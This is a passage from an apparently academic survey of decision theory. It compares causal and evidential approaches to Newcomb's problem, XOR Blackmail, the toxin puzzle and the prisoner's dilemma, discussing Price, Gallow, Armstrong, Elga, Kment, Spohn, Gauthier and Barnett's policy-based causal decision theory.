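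Price himself raises the obvious objection that this is "little more than a verbal trick". Calling a dependence causal does not make it rational to act on it. The change also leaves CDT with no content of its own. An agent could use CDT to correct EDT because her causal beliefs were a separate check on her evidence. If they have to agree with her evidence, CDT can never disagree with EDT. In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner who has read the letter is certain that she has no termites if she pays. If that certainty is enough for causal dependence, paying gets rid of the termites. A psychologist who never errs seems as supernatural as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, so Price would need a further reason to treat the two cases differently.

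Price could answer that Lewis did not make chance an empty notion by tying it to credence. People can still be wrong about the chances and learn them by tossing coins. But the tie between causal belief and evidence makes the usual description of Newcomb's problem inconsistent. The agent is supposed to be certain that her choice has no influence on what is in the box, and also to regard her choice as excellent evidence about what is in it. Price's view requires her to give up one of these beliefs, and he thinks it should be the first. Two-boxers hold both beliefs and see no conflict between them.

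### News from the future

Part of Price's case is that Lewis's advice about crystal balls conflicts with his causal decision theory. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow agrees that this is a problem but thinks a causal theory can solve it. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and an oracle who sees the future has said that it will land tails. Lewis's version of CDT uses the chances to calculate what betting would bring about, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = $25 and recommends it, even though the agent knows she will lose. Gallow instead holds fixed everything causally independent of her choice, including how the coin actually lands, which makes betting a certain loss of $50. This lets the agent use what the oracle told her without changing her idea of causation.

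Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. The psychologist in Newcomb's problem lacks foreknowledge, because his prediction and the agent's act only have a common cause. Suppose instead that on Friday he saw the agent's Monday act in a crystal ball and deposited the million because of what he saw. Her act would then be a cause of the deposit, and CDT would recommend one-boxing without amendment.

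However, an act can cause a prediction without causing what the agent wants. In a case that Gallow adapts from an unpublished paper by Roberts, Santa has wrapped a toy for one of two sisters and a lump of coal for the other. One sister must put a decorative sticker on one of the presents. An oracle tells her that the present with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy. What Santa wrapped and where the sticker goes both affect what the oracle knows, but the sticker doesn't affect what Santa wrapped.

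Suppose that, before she heard the oracle, the girl thought the two presents equally likely to hold the toy. Under CDT she takes account of the oracle first and then compares her options. She gets the toy with probability ½ wherever she puts the sticker, so she has no reason to prefer either present. Christopher Hitchcock's theory reverses the order. The girl first supposes that she puts the sticker on her own present, which leaves the toy and the coal equally likely. She then takes account of the oracle and becomes certain of the toy. If she instead supposes that she puts the sticker on her sister's present, she becomes certain of the coal. The theory therefore requires her to put it on her own.

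Gallow sides with CDT. He imagines that the girl has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, and that somebody else can see inside both presents. Whatever this onlooker sees, they will think the $90 is wasted. This should persuade anyone who thinks the girl has no control over where the toy is. It has less force against Price, who thinks the deliberating agent's point of view matters to what counts as a cause, because it uses somebody else's point of view instead.

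Knowing an outcome in advance also does not put it beyond the agent's control. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and flipping it wins or loses nothing. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. If she flips the black coin, she loses $90. If she flips the white one, the prediction was about that coin, and flipping the black one would have won her $30 on average. If her credence that she will flip the black coin is c, CDT values flipping it at 30 − 120c and flipping the white one at 0. Each option looks worse than the other once she expects to take it, as in Death in Damascus. Gallow thinks this instability is a fault in CDT, but one it already had with ordinary predictors.

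### Learning the arrows from experience

Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *ACDT* proposes a decision procedure that uses experience to determine where the arrows in the causal graph go. ACDT is short for "(a)causal decision theory", and its procedure differs from CDT's in the second and third steps.

1. The agent removes the arrows that lead into her decision, but keeps any information she gained from them.
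2. She adds a possible arrow from her decision to every other node in the graph.
3. She works out which of the resulting graphs fits the world best.
4. She uses that graph to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Armstrong takes no position on what an added arrow represents. It could be backward causation, or it could just be a sign that there is a predictor about. (Spohn also connects the agent's choice to the prediction with an arrow that is no backward cause, but he has a different reason for it.)

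In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares two causal graphs, one with an arrow from her decision to the prediction and one without. If she has played before and tried both one-boxing and two-boxing, she will have found the million nearly every time she took one box and almost never when she took both. The graph with the arrow predicts these results better, so she one-boxes.

Armstrong gives no figures, but suppose that with the arrow the prediction matches her choice 99 times in 100, and that without it the box is equally likely to be full or empty whatever she does. Each match then multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and ten in a row multiply them by more than 900. She may need fewer matches if she averages over the two graphs instead of picking one. One-boxing is better by $979,000 with the arrow and worse by $1,000 without it, so on average it is better once her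 credence in the arrow exceeds 1/980.

A two-boxer can object that the comparison leaves out the most likely graph, in which POLICY is a common cause of the act and the prediction. That graph explains a long run of matches just as well as an arrow from the act to the prediction. Armstrong's agent misses this explanation because she has already cut the arrow from POLICY to ACT. Experimenters also cut the arrows into a treatment, but they do it by assigning the treatment at random, so that nothing else influences both the treatment and the result. The agent's trials lack this safeguard, and if she decided by tossing a coin that the psychologist could not foresee, the matches would stop. Whether experience supports the arrow from act to prediction therefore depends on whether her ordinary, predictable choices count as experiments.

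In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner has more to learn from experience, because she has to consider an arrow from her decision to the termites as well as one to the letter. Armstrong expects that after enough similar cases, she will learn that the termite arrow doesn't make her predictions more accurate, and will then refuse to pay. Until then, she may pay. If she averages over the graphs, a credence of just over one in a thousand in the termite arrow is enough to make her pay, since paying costs $1,000 and the termites cost $1,000,000. Armstrong considers allowing new arrows only to nodes that used to have arrows into the decision, which would exclude the termites from the start. He decides against it because one of those nodes, the agent's decision algorithm, is a logical object that might not exist physically.

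An agent who meets Newcomb's problem only once has no trials of her own to learn from. She may have watched other people play, but the procedure doesn't establish that their results are evidence about her own graph, so she has to learn that as well. In some problems she never gets any results. Armstrong imagines a version in which the money may go to a charity she supports, but she never sees the money and cannot find out whether the charity or the predictor exists. The same difficulty arises with the duplicate on the other side of the universe, because the agent will never learn what the duplicate did.

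Armstrong suggests giving the agent better prior probabilities, for example ones that favour the arrow whenever she has the kind of evidence that would convince us that a predictor is accurate. This would work, but the designer of the priors would then decide when a prediction counts as an effect of the act, which the agent was supposed to learn from experience.

### Elga's dilemma

Most causal theories hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, whatever causal arrows they add. If the laws are deterministic, an agent cannot always hold both fixed when evaluating an act. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, builds on cases by Arif Ahmed to show how much trouble this causes. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and all the main versions of CDT, which differ only in how they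 carry out the supposition.

Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws, such as Newton's, holds without exception. The agent thinks D is probably true. She must either raise her hand or keep it down, and she faces one of two problems.

In *Betting on the laws*, an agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She gets 1 for endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood, and 0 otherwise. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

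In *Newcomb on the past*, she no longer cares about D. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She gets a large amount M if H is true, and a small amount T if she keeps her hand down. H is about 1900, so she cannot influence it. Keeping her hand down is better by T whether or not H is true, so a two-boxer should keep it down.

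If D is true, then H is true exactly when she raises her hand. Two of the possibilities therefore get probability 0, whichever theory supplies the rest:

| | H and D | H and not-D | not-H and D | not-H and not-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The proof then takes three steps.

1. In Betting on the laws, raising her hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f. For the theory to recommend raising it, a must be greater than d + f.
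2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For the theory to recommend keeping it down however small T is compared with M, a + b must be no greater than d.
3. No probability is negative, so step 1 makes a greater than d and step 2 makes a no greater than d. Both cannot be true.

To two-box on the past, the agent has to suppose that H could be true even though she keeps her hand down. That is possible only if D is false. But then keeping her hand down looks like a good way to win a bet against D.

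Elga also proves that if her credence in D is above ½, no way of supposing an act leaves her credences in both H and D unchanged. If one did, a + b would equal d and a would equal e. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1, so a, which is her credence in D, could not be more than ½. The intervention formula from the start of the report cannot hold both fixed either, because it divides by the probability of the act given everything that does not descend from it. When those facts include H and D, the probability of keeping her hand down is 0, so the formula is undefined.

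An agent could hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. Elga mentions this possibility but notes that nobody has said which to hold fixed when a choice combines both kinds of bet. He considers himself a causal decision theorist and does not endorse a solution.

### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco objects that the proof uses the same credences for both problems. The agent may begin with the same credences, but the prizes differ, and thinking about the prizes changes how confident she is that she will raise her hand. That changes her credences about the past.

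Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the woman would go. The woman is 75 per cent confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will stay, and does. In a Newcomb version, she instead has $20 in her bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and can collect $5 in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going is $5 better at any credence, so she goes. She starts with the same credences in both problems, but ends the first nearly certain that the predictor expected her to stay and the second nearly certain that the predictor expected her to go. With the credences she ends with in the second problem,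 going would have been the better choice in the first.

If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, their payoffs add together to make a new problem. Keeping her hand down is no longer better in every state unless T is larger than the prize for betting correctly on the laws, so two-boxers aren't committed to the same verdict whatever the payoffs are.

Given Fusco's reply, Elga's proof does not show that nobody who starts with these credences can make both choices. But Elga's other result needs only one problem and one set of credences. Suppose the agent has deliberated about the laws until she is certain that she will raise her hand, and her credence in D is 0.9. Her credence in H is then at least 0.9 too. If she keeps that credence fixed while supposing that she keeps her hand down, D must be false wherever H is true, so denying D is worth at least 0.9, while endorsing it is worth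 0.9. She therefore has no reason to prefer the sensible bet unless she lets the past vary with her act.

Fusco says that her approach does not commit her to letting either the past or the laws vary. She describes a New Jersey case in which the woman is certain that the predictor used the true deterministic laws, and deliberation works there as before. But the prizes in that case depend only on the prediction. When they depend on the laws, a causal theory still seems to need an account of whether the past or the laws vary.

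### Kment's amendment

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that causation matters to a choice because it determines what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose an agent can press a button that will improve the world, and knows that if she does not, Mary will soon press another button with the same result. Pressing would cause the improvement, but she has no reason to press, since the world will improve anyway. Kment therefore proposes that she ask which act has the best outcome given all the facts that her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws of nature.

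If those facts rule out an act, the question has no answer for that act. Under standard CDT, she then considers the nearest possible worlds in which she performs it, even though those worlds differ in something she was supposed to hold fixed. Kment instead has her assume, for each act in turn, that the unaffected facts allow it. She evaluates raising her hand using her credences given that the past and the laws permit her to raise it, and does the same for keeping it down.

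Suppose that her credence in D is 0.9, that H has probability 0.5 whether or not D is true, and that if D is false the laws leave both acts open. The probability that the past and the laws permit her to raise her hand is then 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that they permit her to keep it down is the same. In Betting on the laws, raising her hand is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and keeping it down is worth 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, so she raises her hand, which is the sensible bet. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth about 0.91M and keeping it down about 0.09M + T, so if M is much larger than T she raises her hand there as well. Kment avoids the dilemma by giving up two-boxing in the second problem.

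He argues that the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing fails anyway when the past and the laws settle the act. In a case of Ahmed's, an agent who is certain of determinism bets on whether the past and the laws already ensure that she will keep her arm down. If they do, raising it would win her $10 and keeping it down would win her $1. If they do not, raising it would lose her $1 and keeping it down would lose her $10. Raising it is $9 better either way, but given determinism, she is certain to lose $1 if she raises her arm and to win $1 if she keeps it down.

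Joyce defends the dominance reasoning in a similar case. He says that if determinism is true, the agent has no real choice, so she should compare her options assuming it is false. Kment answers with a bet on whether determinism is true. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to favour the second option, even for someone who is almost certain of determinism.

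In Newcomb's problem, Kment's theory agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle her act, and with CDT if she is certain that they do not. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. If she believes that the past and the laws give one of her options a chance of 0.9999, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she believes that they completely settle which option she takes, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The objection is that such a small change in belief should not make such a large difference to these values. Kment replies that her credence that the million is there, given that she is able to take one box, changes just as sharply.

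A credence in determinism of about 0.2 per cent is enough to make the agent one-box, if she is equally likely to take one box or two and thinks the prediction is no evidence about her choice when the past leaves that choice open. Few people could be that confident that determinism is false, so in practice the amendment would make most people one-box.

But it would not make them one-box for the reason that Barnett and other critics of CDT give, since Kment's theory does not distinguish predictors from lesions. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws settle her act will follow EDT and pay in XOR Blackmail. She will also give up smoking, unless the tickle defence shows that her choice is no evidence about whether she has the lesion.

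## Treating the decision as a common cause

Unlike Kment's theory, Spohn's amendment to CDT distinguishes predictors from lesions, using only ordinary causes. Spohn separates two events that decision theorists usually treat as one, the act and the decision that causes it. When an agent reaches for one box, the reaching is her act. Her decision is the state of mind that made her reach, which Spohn takes to include her relevant beliefs and desires as well as the intention they led to. A decision can come long before the act and can have effects besides the act. If the prediction is one of those effects, a causal decision theorist has a reason to decide on one box.

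### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks this is easiest to see in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening, a scientist asks a woman to form the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. If she has formed the intention by midnight, she gets $10,000. The scientist checks with a "cerebroscope" that reads her mind, and the reward depends only on the reading, so she does not have to drink the toxin to get the money.

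By noon the cerebroscope reading is complete, and drinking can only make her ill. She can foresee this the evening before, so it seems that she cannot really intend to drink, and the cerebroscope would detect a pretense.

An ordinary causal graph of the puzzle has an arrow from drinking to how she feels afterwards, and another from the cerebroscope's reading to the reward. No path leads from drinking to the reward, so under CDT she should not drink. But the scientist is paying for an intention, and the graph has no node for it. Spohn adds one and calls the result a *reflexive* graph, because it represents the agent's own decision as one of the causes in her situation.

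If she makes up her mind only at noon, her decision affects nothing except whether she drinks, and she should decide not to. If she makes up her mind before midnight, her decision causes both the cerebroscope's reading and her drinking the next day. She can then have both $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, or neither, so she decides to drink, and at noon she does so without reconsidering.

This requires the agent to be firmly resolved, which for Spohn includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. He imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An onlooker can say she decided twice. But she could not have seen it that way when she made the promise, because someone who expects to decide a question again has not yet decided it. Therefore, in a reflexive graph, each act has exactly one decision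 as its direct cause.

One might doubt that a rational person could be resolved in this way. Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or choose a holiday destination months ahead. But they don't usually expect to have a good reason to drop the plan, and the woman with the toxin does. Spohn could reply that she has already taken this reason into account, since she learns nothing new overnight and accepted the sickness in exchange for the money. But this shows only that being resolved to drink is the best thing she can do before midnight, not that drinking is the best thing she can do at noon. Joyce distinguishes becoming a one-boxer from one-boxing, and could draw the same distinction here.

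### The same structure in Newcomb's problem

Spohn proposes that the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem likewise has two effects. Arrows run from DECISION to ACT and to PREDICTION, which settles what is in the box. Suppose that the prediction matches her decision 99 times in 100 and that she always does what she decides. If she supposes an intervention on DECISION, she gets the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for deciding to one-box and $11,000 for deciding to two-box. Every arrow in the graph is still an ordinary causal arrow that runs forward in time, and the agent chooses the decision with the best effects.

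A two-boxer will say that the question was about the act. Spohn answers that the reflexive and ordinary graphs represent the same choice, so we should be able to derive the ordinary graph by removing the decision from the reflexive one. He gives a rule for doing this.

### Removing the decision from the graph

The rule builds on a more general one for leaving any variable C out of a causal graph. The other variables keep the arrows between them, and one draws a new arrow from A to a later variable B in any of these cases:

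- C was a link in a chain from A to B;
- C was a common cause of A and B;
- C caused B, and A and C both caused some third variable that came before B.

Spohn proves that the smaller graph correctly represents how the remaining variables depend on each other, unless some of the probabilities happen to cancel out. But not all of its arrows stand for direct influence. For example, falling air pressure makes a barometer drop and later brings a storm. A graph that omits the air pressure has an arrow from the barometer to the storm, even though barometers do not cause storms.

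For an agent's present decision, Spohn modifies the rule as follows.

1. Delete DECISION, and draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects.
2. Draw an arrow from the act to every other effect of the decision, including any that came before the act.
3. Remove all arrows that lead into the act, as CDT requires.

In Newcomb's problem, the second step produces an arrow from ACT, on Monday, back to PREDICTION, on Friday. With this arrow, CDT's usual formula recommends one-boxing. Spohn agrees that it would be absurd to think that refusing a bill on Monday causes a payment on Friday. He calls such an arrow a "shadow arrow". It is what remains of the decision's influence on both the act and the prediction after one deletes the decision.

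Under the general rule, this arrow would have run forward in time, from PREDICTION to ACT, and the third step would then have removed it. If the psychologist had read the agent's decision on Tuesday instead, the arrow would have run from the act to the reading, and the third step would have left it in place. Spohn thinks the date of the reading should not make this difference, because the decision is a common cause in both cases, so he draws the arrow from the act in both.

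This argument shows that the two cases should be treated alike, but not that the arrow should be kept in both. A two-boxer can also treat them alike, by removing the arrow from DECISION to ACT before deleting DECISION. No arrow then connects the act with the psychologist's reading, whether the reading took place on Friday or on Tuesday. So the rule cannot settle the dispute by itself. To justify his order of steps, Spohn needs a further claim about where the agent is in the graph. He places her at the first decision, which she knows she is making. If she is there, she has reason to consider everything the decision causes.

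Spohn thinks it is central to CDT that a deliberating agent does not use probabilities for her own options and treats her act as having no causes. His reflexive graph seems to violate both principles, since it represents the cause of her act and lets her predict it as she would predict anyone else's. But the ordinary graph he derives from it satisfies both, so he concludes that he has kept the core of the theory and changed only its verdict.

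### Eells's graph and the three smokers

Ellery Eells had put the decision into a causal graph as early as 1982 and concluded that a rational agent two-boxes. Since neither the prediction nor the act causes the other, he inferred that they have a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is. He drew arrows from this unknown cause to the prediction and to the decision, and from the decision to the act. An agent who knows what she has decided gets no further evidence about the unknown cause from her act (the reasoning of the tickle defence). Removing the decision by Spohn's rule adds no arrow between act and prediction, because the act was the decision's only effect.

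Spohn agrees with Eells that outside causes influence an act only through the agent's state of mind. When he has lost his glasses, for example, the ideal plan would be to look in the office if they are there and in the fridge if they are there, but he can't follow it because where he looks can depend only on what he believes. Unlike Eells, he suggests that the common cause is the decision itself. The two graphs then differ in whether the prediction is an effect of the decision or of something before it.

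Three stories about smoking show why this matters. In the first, which is true, smoking causes lung cancer, so people should not smoke. In the second, the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, as in Eells's graph. Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a woman who wants to smoke in this case should do so. In the third, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some other route. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this would not smoke, and would not even want to.

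Spohn gives these verdicts as a causal decision theorist. He says two-boxing cannot be what defines CDT, because philosophers class Eells as an evidentialist even though he recommends two-boxing. Unlike an evidentialist, Spohn counts a correlation only if the agent's decision produces it by causing both of the correlated things. Under this test, the psychologist's prediction differs from the termites in XOR Blackmail, because the homeowner's decision about paying may have influenced the prediction but did not affect whether her house has termites.

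The third story is less convincing than the other two. People do not usually choose their desires. A woman who already wants to smoke has suffered whatever harm the desire does, and smoking would do her no further harm. Spohn's verdict therefore depends on counting the desire as part of what she decides, but instrumental rationality normally takes an agent's desires as given. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the agent wants money whichever way she decides, and only her intention has to differ.

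### When the agent made up her mind

In Newcomb's problem, nobody asks the agent to decide early, as the scientist does in the toxin puzzle. In Barnett's version, the agent first hears of the offer on Monday. If she only starts deliberating then, her decision comes too late to influence the prediction the psychologist made the previous Friday. He must have relied on something else about her, as in Eells's graph, and she should take the thousand dollars.

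Spohn considers this the misleading part of the story. An agent who begins to deliberate on Monday may not make her decision then. She may discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and the psychologist could have predicted her choice by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn compares this to most people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold even if the question has never occurred to them. He says that introspection often shows people that they had decided something before they reflected on it. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only weak part and that his account of the toxin puzzle does not share it.

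The comparison with polar bears makes it plausible that a person can be disposed to choose one box without knowing it. It is harder to see why this disposition counts as a decision. By Spohn's own standard, a resolved person refuses to reconsider, which requires having already considered the question.

It is also unclear what deliberation could achieve on Monday. If the agent's deliberation could still go either way, she had not decided by Friday, and the psychologist was studying her character or habits. If it could not, she is only finding out what she decided earlier, and the advice to one-box is no use to her. Spohn could say that his theory describes what a rational person would have been committed to. His reasoning would not be circular, because his graph requires only that she was committed one way or the other, and one-boxing is the better commitment. But she never compared the two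 and chose between them. Spohn's argument is therefore strongest when the agent knows about the prediction before the psychologist makes it. Ordinary CDT already tells her to bind herself to one-boxing in that case if she can, and Spohn adds the claim that being resolved is enough to bind her.

### Other ways to model the choice

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with another defence of one-boxing, which he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. He adds non-causal knowledge, which he calls "epistemic contours", to a Pearl-style causal model. Such a model can presumably include the agent's knowledge that predictions match choices without an early decision to explain it. But any model that admits non-causal knowledge needs a way to exclude some of it. In Spohn's second story, the smoker also knows that people who smoke tend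 to have the gene, and this should not stop her from smoking. FDT has a similar problem, since it needs a way to determine which systems compute the agent's function.

Like Spohn, Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek trace the disagreement between CDT and EDT to the causes of the act. Their *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) distinguishes conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016) explains this distinction by adding a new cause of the act to the graph, independent of all its other causes. The new cause can set the act to any value or leave it to its usual causes. An agent who conditions on the new cause setting her act to a particular value fixes what she does but learns nothing about the other causes, so her credence that the million is there stays at q. If she conditions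 on the act itself, she gets EDT's figures.

Schwarz explains in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that, on this view, everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only about whether the agent's choice is an intervention. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek say that the two sides accept the same normative principles but disagree "about the causal processes at work in the context of decision making".

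If this is right, a two-boxer has to be very sure of her view of those processes. Suppose an agent has credence s that her choice is an intervention, and thinks this is equally likely whichever option she takes. Her credence that the opaque box contains the million is then higher by 0.98(1 − s) given one-boxing than given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility if this difference exceeds 0.001, so she should two-box only if s is above about 0.999. A traditional two-boxer would reject this calculation, since she holds the prediction fixed even if her choice has ordinary causes.

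Spohn says his early version of CDT is very close to Glymour and Meek's account, in which an intervention influences the outcome only through the act. His reflexive model extends both by letting the decision determine the act and also influence the prediction by a separate route. The agent can therefore regard her act as entirely under her control and still expect the prediction to match it.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

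Spohn applies the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. The usual solution concept in game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player would do better by changing her own choice while the other's stays the same. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
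| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Spohn proposes another concept, the *dependency equilibrium*, in which a player's beliefs about the other's choice may vary with her own. Let p be a probability distribution over the four combinations of choices, and let u be Ann's utility. In a dependency equilibrium, for every act a that Ann has some chance of choosing and every alternative a′,

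Σ_b p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a′) · u(a′, b),

where b ranges over Bob's acts. The same must hold for Bob with the roles reversed.

Suppose that both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.125. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to prefer one option over the other, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

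Joint cooperation belongs to a family of equilibria in which each player cooperates with some probability x and both options have an expected value of 1 + x. The family runs from x = 0, where both players are certain to defect, to x = 1, where both are certain to cooperate and each gets 2. At x = 1, probabilities conditional on defection are undefined because defection has probability 0, so Spohn takes their limit as the probability of defection approaches 0. For joint cooperation to be an equilibrium, Ann must think that if she defected, Bob would be at least as likely to defect as to cooperate. Otherwise she could expect more than 2 by defecting.

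Spohn had the idea in the early 1980s but put it aside because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. He later decided that a common cause could explain the dependence. In a more recent paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus say that the two prisoners have long committed crimes together and have had many chances to influence each other's beliefs and intentions. The prisoners need not give up the resulting expectations when the police put them in separate cells.

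Whether this justifies cooperation from a causal point of view depends on the kind of common cause. If the prisoners' shared past influenced both decisions, but neither decision influenced the other, the case has the structure of Eells's graph. Ann's decision is then only evidence about Bob's, so she should defect, by the reasoning Spohn applies to the smoker with the gene. To cooperate for Spohn's reasons, she would need to have made up her mind to cooperate early enough for Bob to notice and respond. Partners in crime may satisfy this condition, unlike duplicates who have never met.

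Joint cooperation is also not the only dependency equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one, including joint defection. Spohn and colleagues prove that any combination of choices at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Joint cooperation qualifies because it is better for both players than joint defection. But other dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose two people each get 2 if they both go to one café, 1 if they both go to another, and nothing if they miss each other. If each is certain that the other will go to whichever café she does not, each expects to get nothing at either café, and these beliefs are in equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues mention adding a rule that players choose an equilibrium they cannot all improve on, but they leave open how to choose when there are several.

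## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Spohn's argument for one-boxing is weakest when the agent first hears of the psychologist's offer on Monday, because she had decided nothing about it when he made his prediction on Friday. But on Friday she already had a disposition to make decisions in a certain way, even if she had never thought about such an offer. Some philosophers hold that she should evaluate this disposition, or policy, and that an act is rational if it comes from a good policy.

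### Gauthier on dispositions

David Gauthier defended a view of this kind in his work on morality and self-interest. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and both do better harvesting together than alone. He will help her if he expects her help in return. But she is moving to Florida after the harvest, so once he has helped her, she has nothing to gain by helping him. If she always chooses the act with the best consequences from that moment on, she will not help. He can foresee this, so he leaves her to harvest alone.

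An agent could win another person's help by sincerely assuring him of hers, but she cannot sincerely assure him if she believes she will have good reason to break her word. Gauthier's early solution, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), was that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) summarises Gauthier as concluding that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another act would bring more utility.

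In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects that a useful disposition can still lead to irrational acts. He imagines two people on a desert island who cannot hide their intentions from each other. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other can defend himself only by becoming someone who ignores threats, since there is then no point in threatening him. But in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it is rational to keep the coconut and die, but he later revised his view.

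By 1994, Gauthier held that an agent should honour a commitment only if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. The farmer's commitment passes this test, because even after repaying her neighbour she is better off than if she had harvested alone. The toxin puzzle passes too, so Gauthier thinks the woman in it should drink. Threats normally fail. Suppose the farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair if her neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and he stops anyway. If she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers.

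The test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose repaying her neighbour will leave the farmer with 8 if she is lucky (probability 0.8) and with 0 if she is not. Harvesting alone would give her 5. She can expect 6.4 from the exchange in advance, but if she is unlucky, she will be worse off than if she had promised nothing, so she will not repay him. The neighbour gets 10 if she repays him, 0 if she does not, and 9 if they harvest separately. He can therefore expect only 8 from helping her, so he refuses.

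Gauthier's solution is for her to adopt a general policy of giving and honouring such assurances. When an assurance turns out badly, she compares her position with what she could have expected without the policy, and her gains on other occasions may make up for the loss. But no policy can commit her to carrying out a threat if she would lose more by doing so than she could gain from the policy as a whole.

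Parfit reports a more general objection from Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally started from the standard theory, that an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued that it would be best for her to believe his theory instead. Kagan objects that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, and *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* develops a version meant to avoid problems in his early formulation. Kagan's objection still applies to anyone who infers that one-boxing is rational because CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer.

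### Barnett's formula

Barnett lists Gauthier among his forerunners but does not make that inference. His theory, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), keeps CDT's method of calculation but applies it to the agent's policy, her way of turning decision problems into acts. He argues that an agent deciding what to do in Newcomb's problem is in a sense deciding what to do in all such problems, and concludes that the node for her physical act is the wrong place to intervene.

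A PCDT graph must contain a node POLICY with an arrow to ACT. For each act a that is open to the agent in the problem she faces, let π_a be the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does a in that problem. These propositions are the only values that POLICY can take. Two policies that agree about the present problem therefore count as the same, however much they differ elsewhere. Barnett also requires that the policy fix the act:

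Cr(ACT = a | POLICY = π_a) = 1.

The expected utility of an act is then

EU_PCDT(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) · U(o),

and the agent performs the act for which this is highest.

In Newcomb's problem, whichever value the agent gives POLICY, the psychologist has predicted her act correctly with probability 0.99. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These are EDT's figures, although every arrow in the graph is causal and runs forward in time. They match for two reasons. No arrow leads into POLICY in Barnett's graph, so an intervention there has no arrows to remove. The factor that the intervention formula divides by is simply the agent's credence in the policy, and the result is an ordinary conditional probability. And because the policy fixes the act, learning which act she performs is the same as learning which policy she has. Hence

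Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) = Cr(o | POLICY = π_a) = Cr(o | ACT = a).

The two theories can disagree if POLICY has causes of its own, or if the agent has already observed one of its effects.

### The smoking lesion

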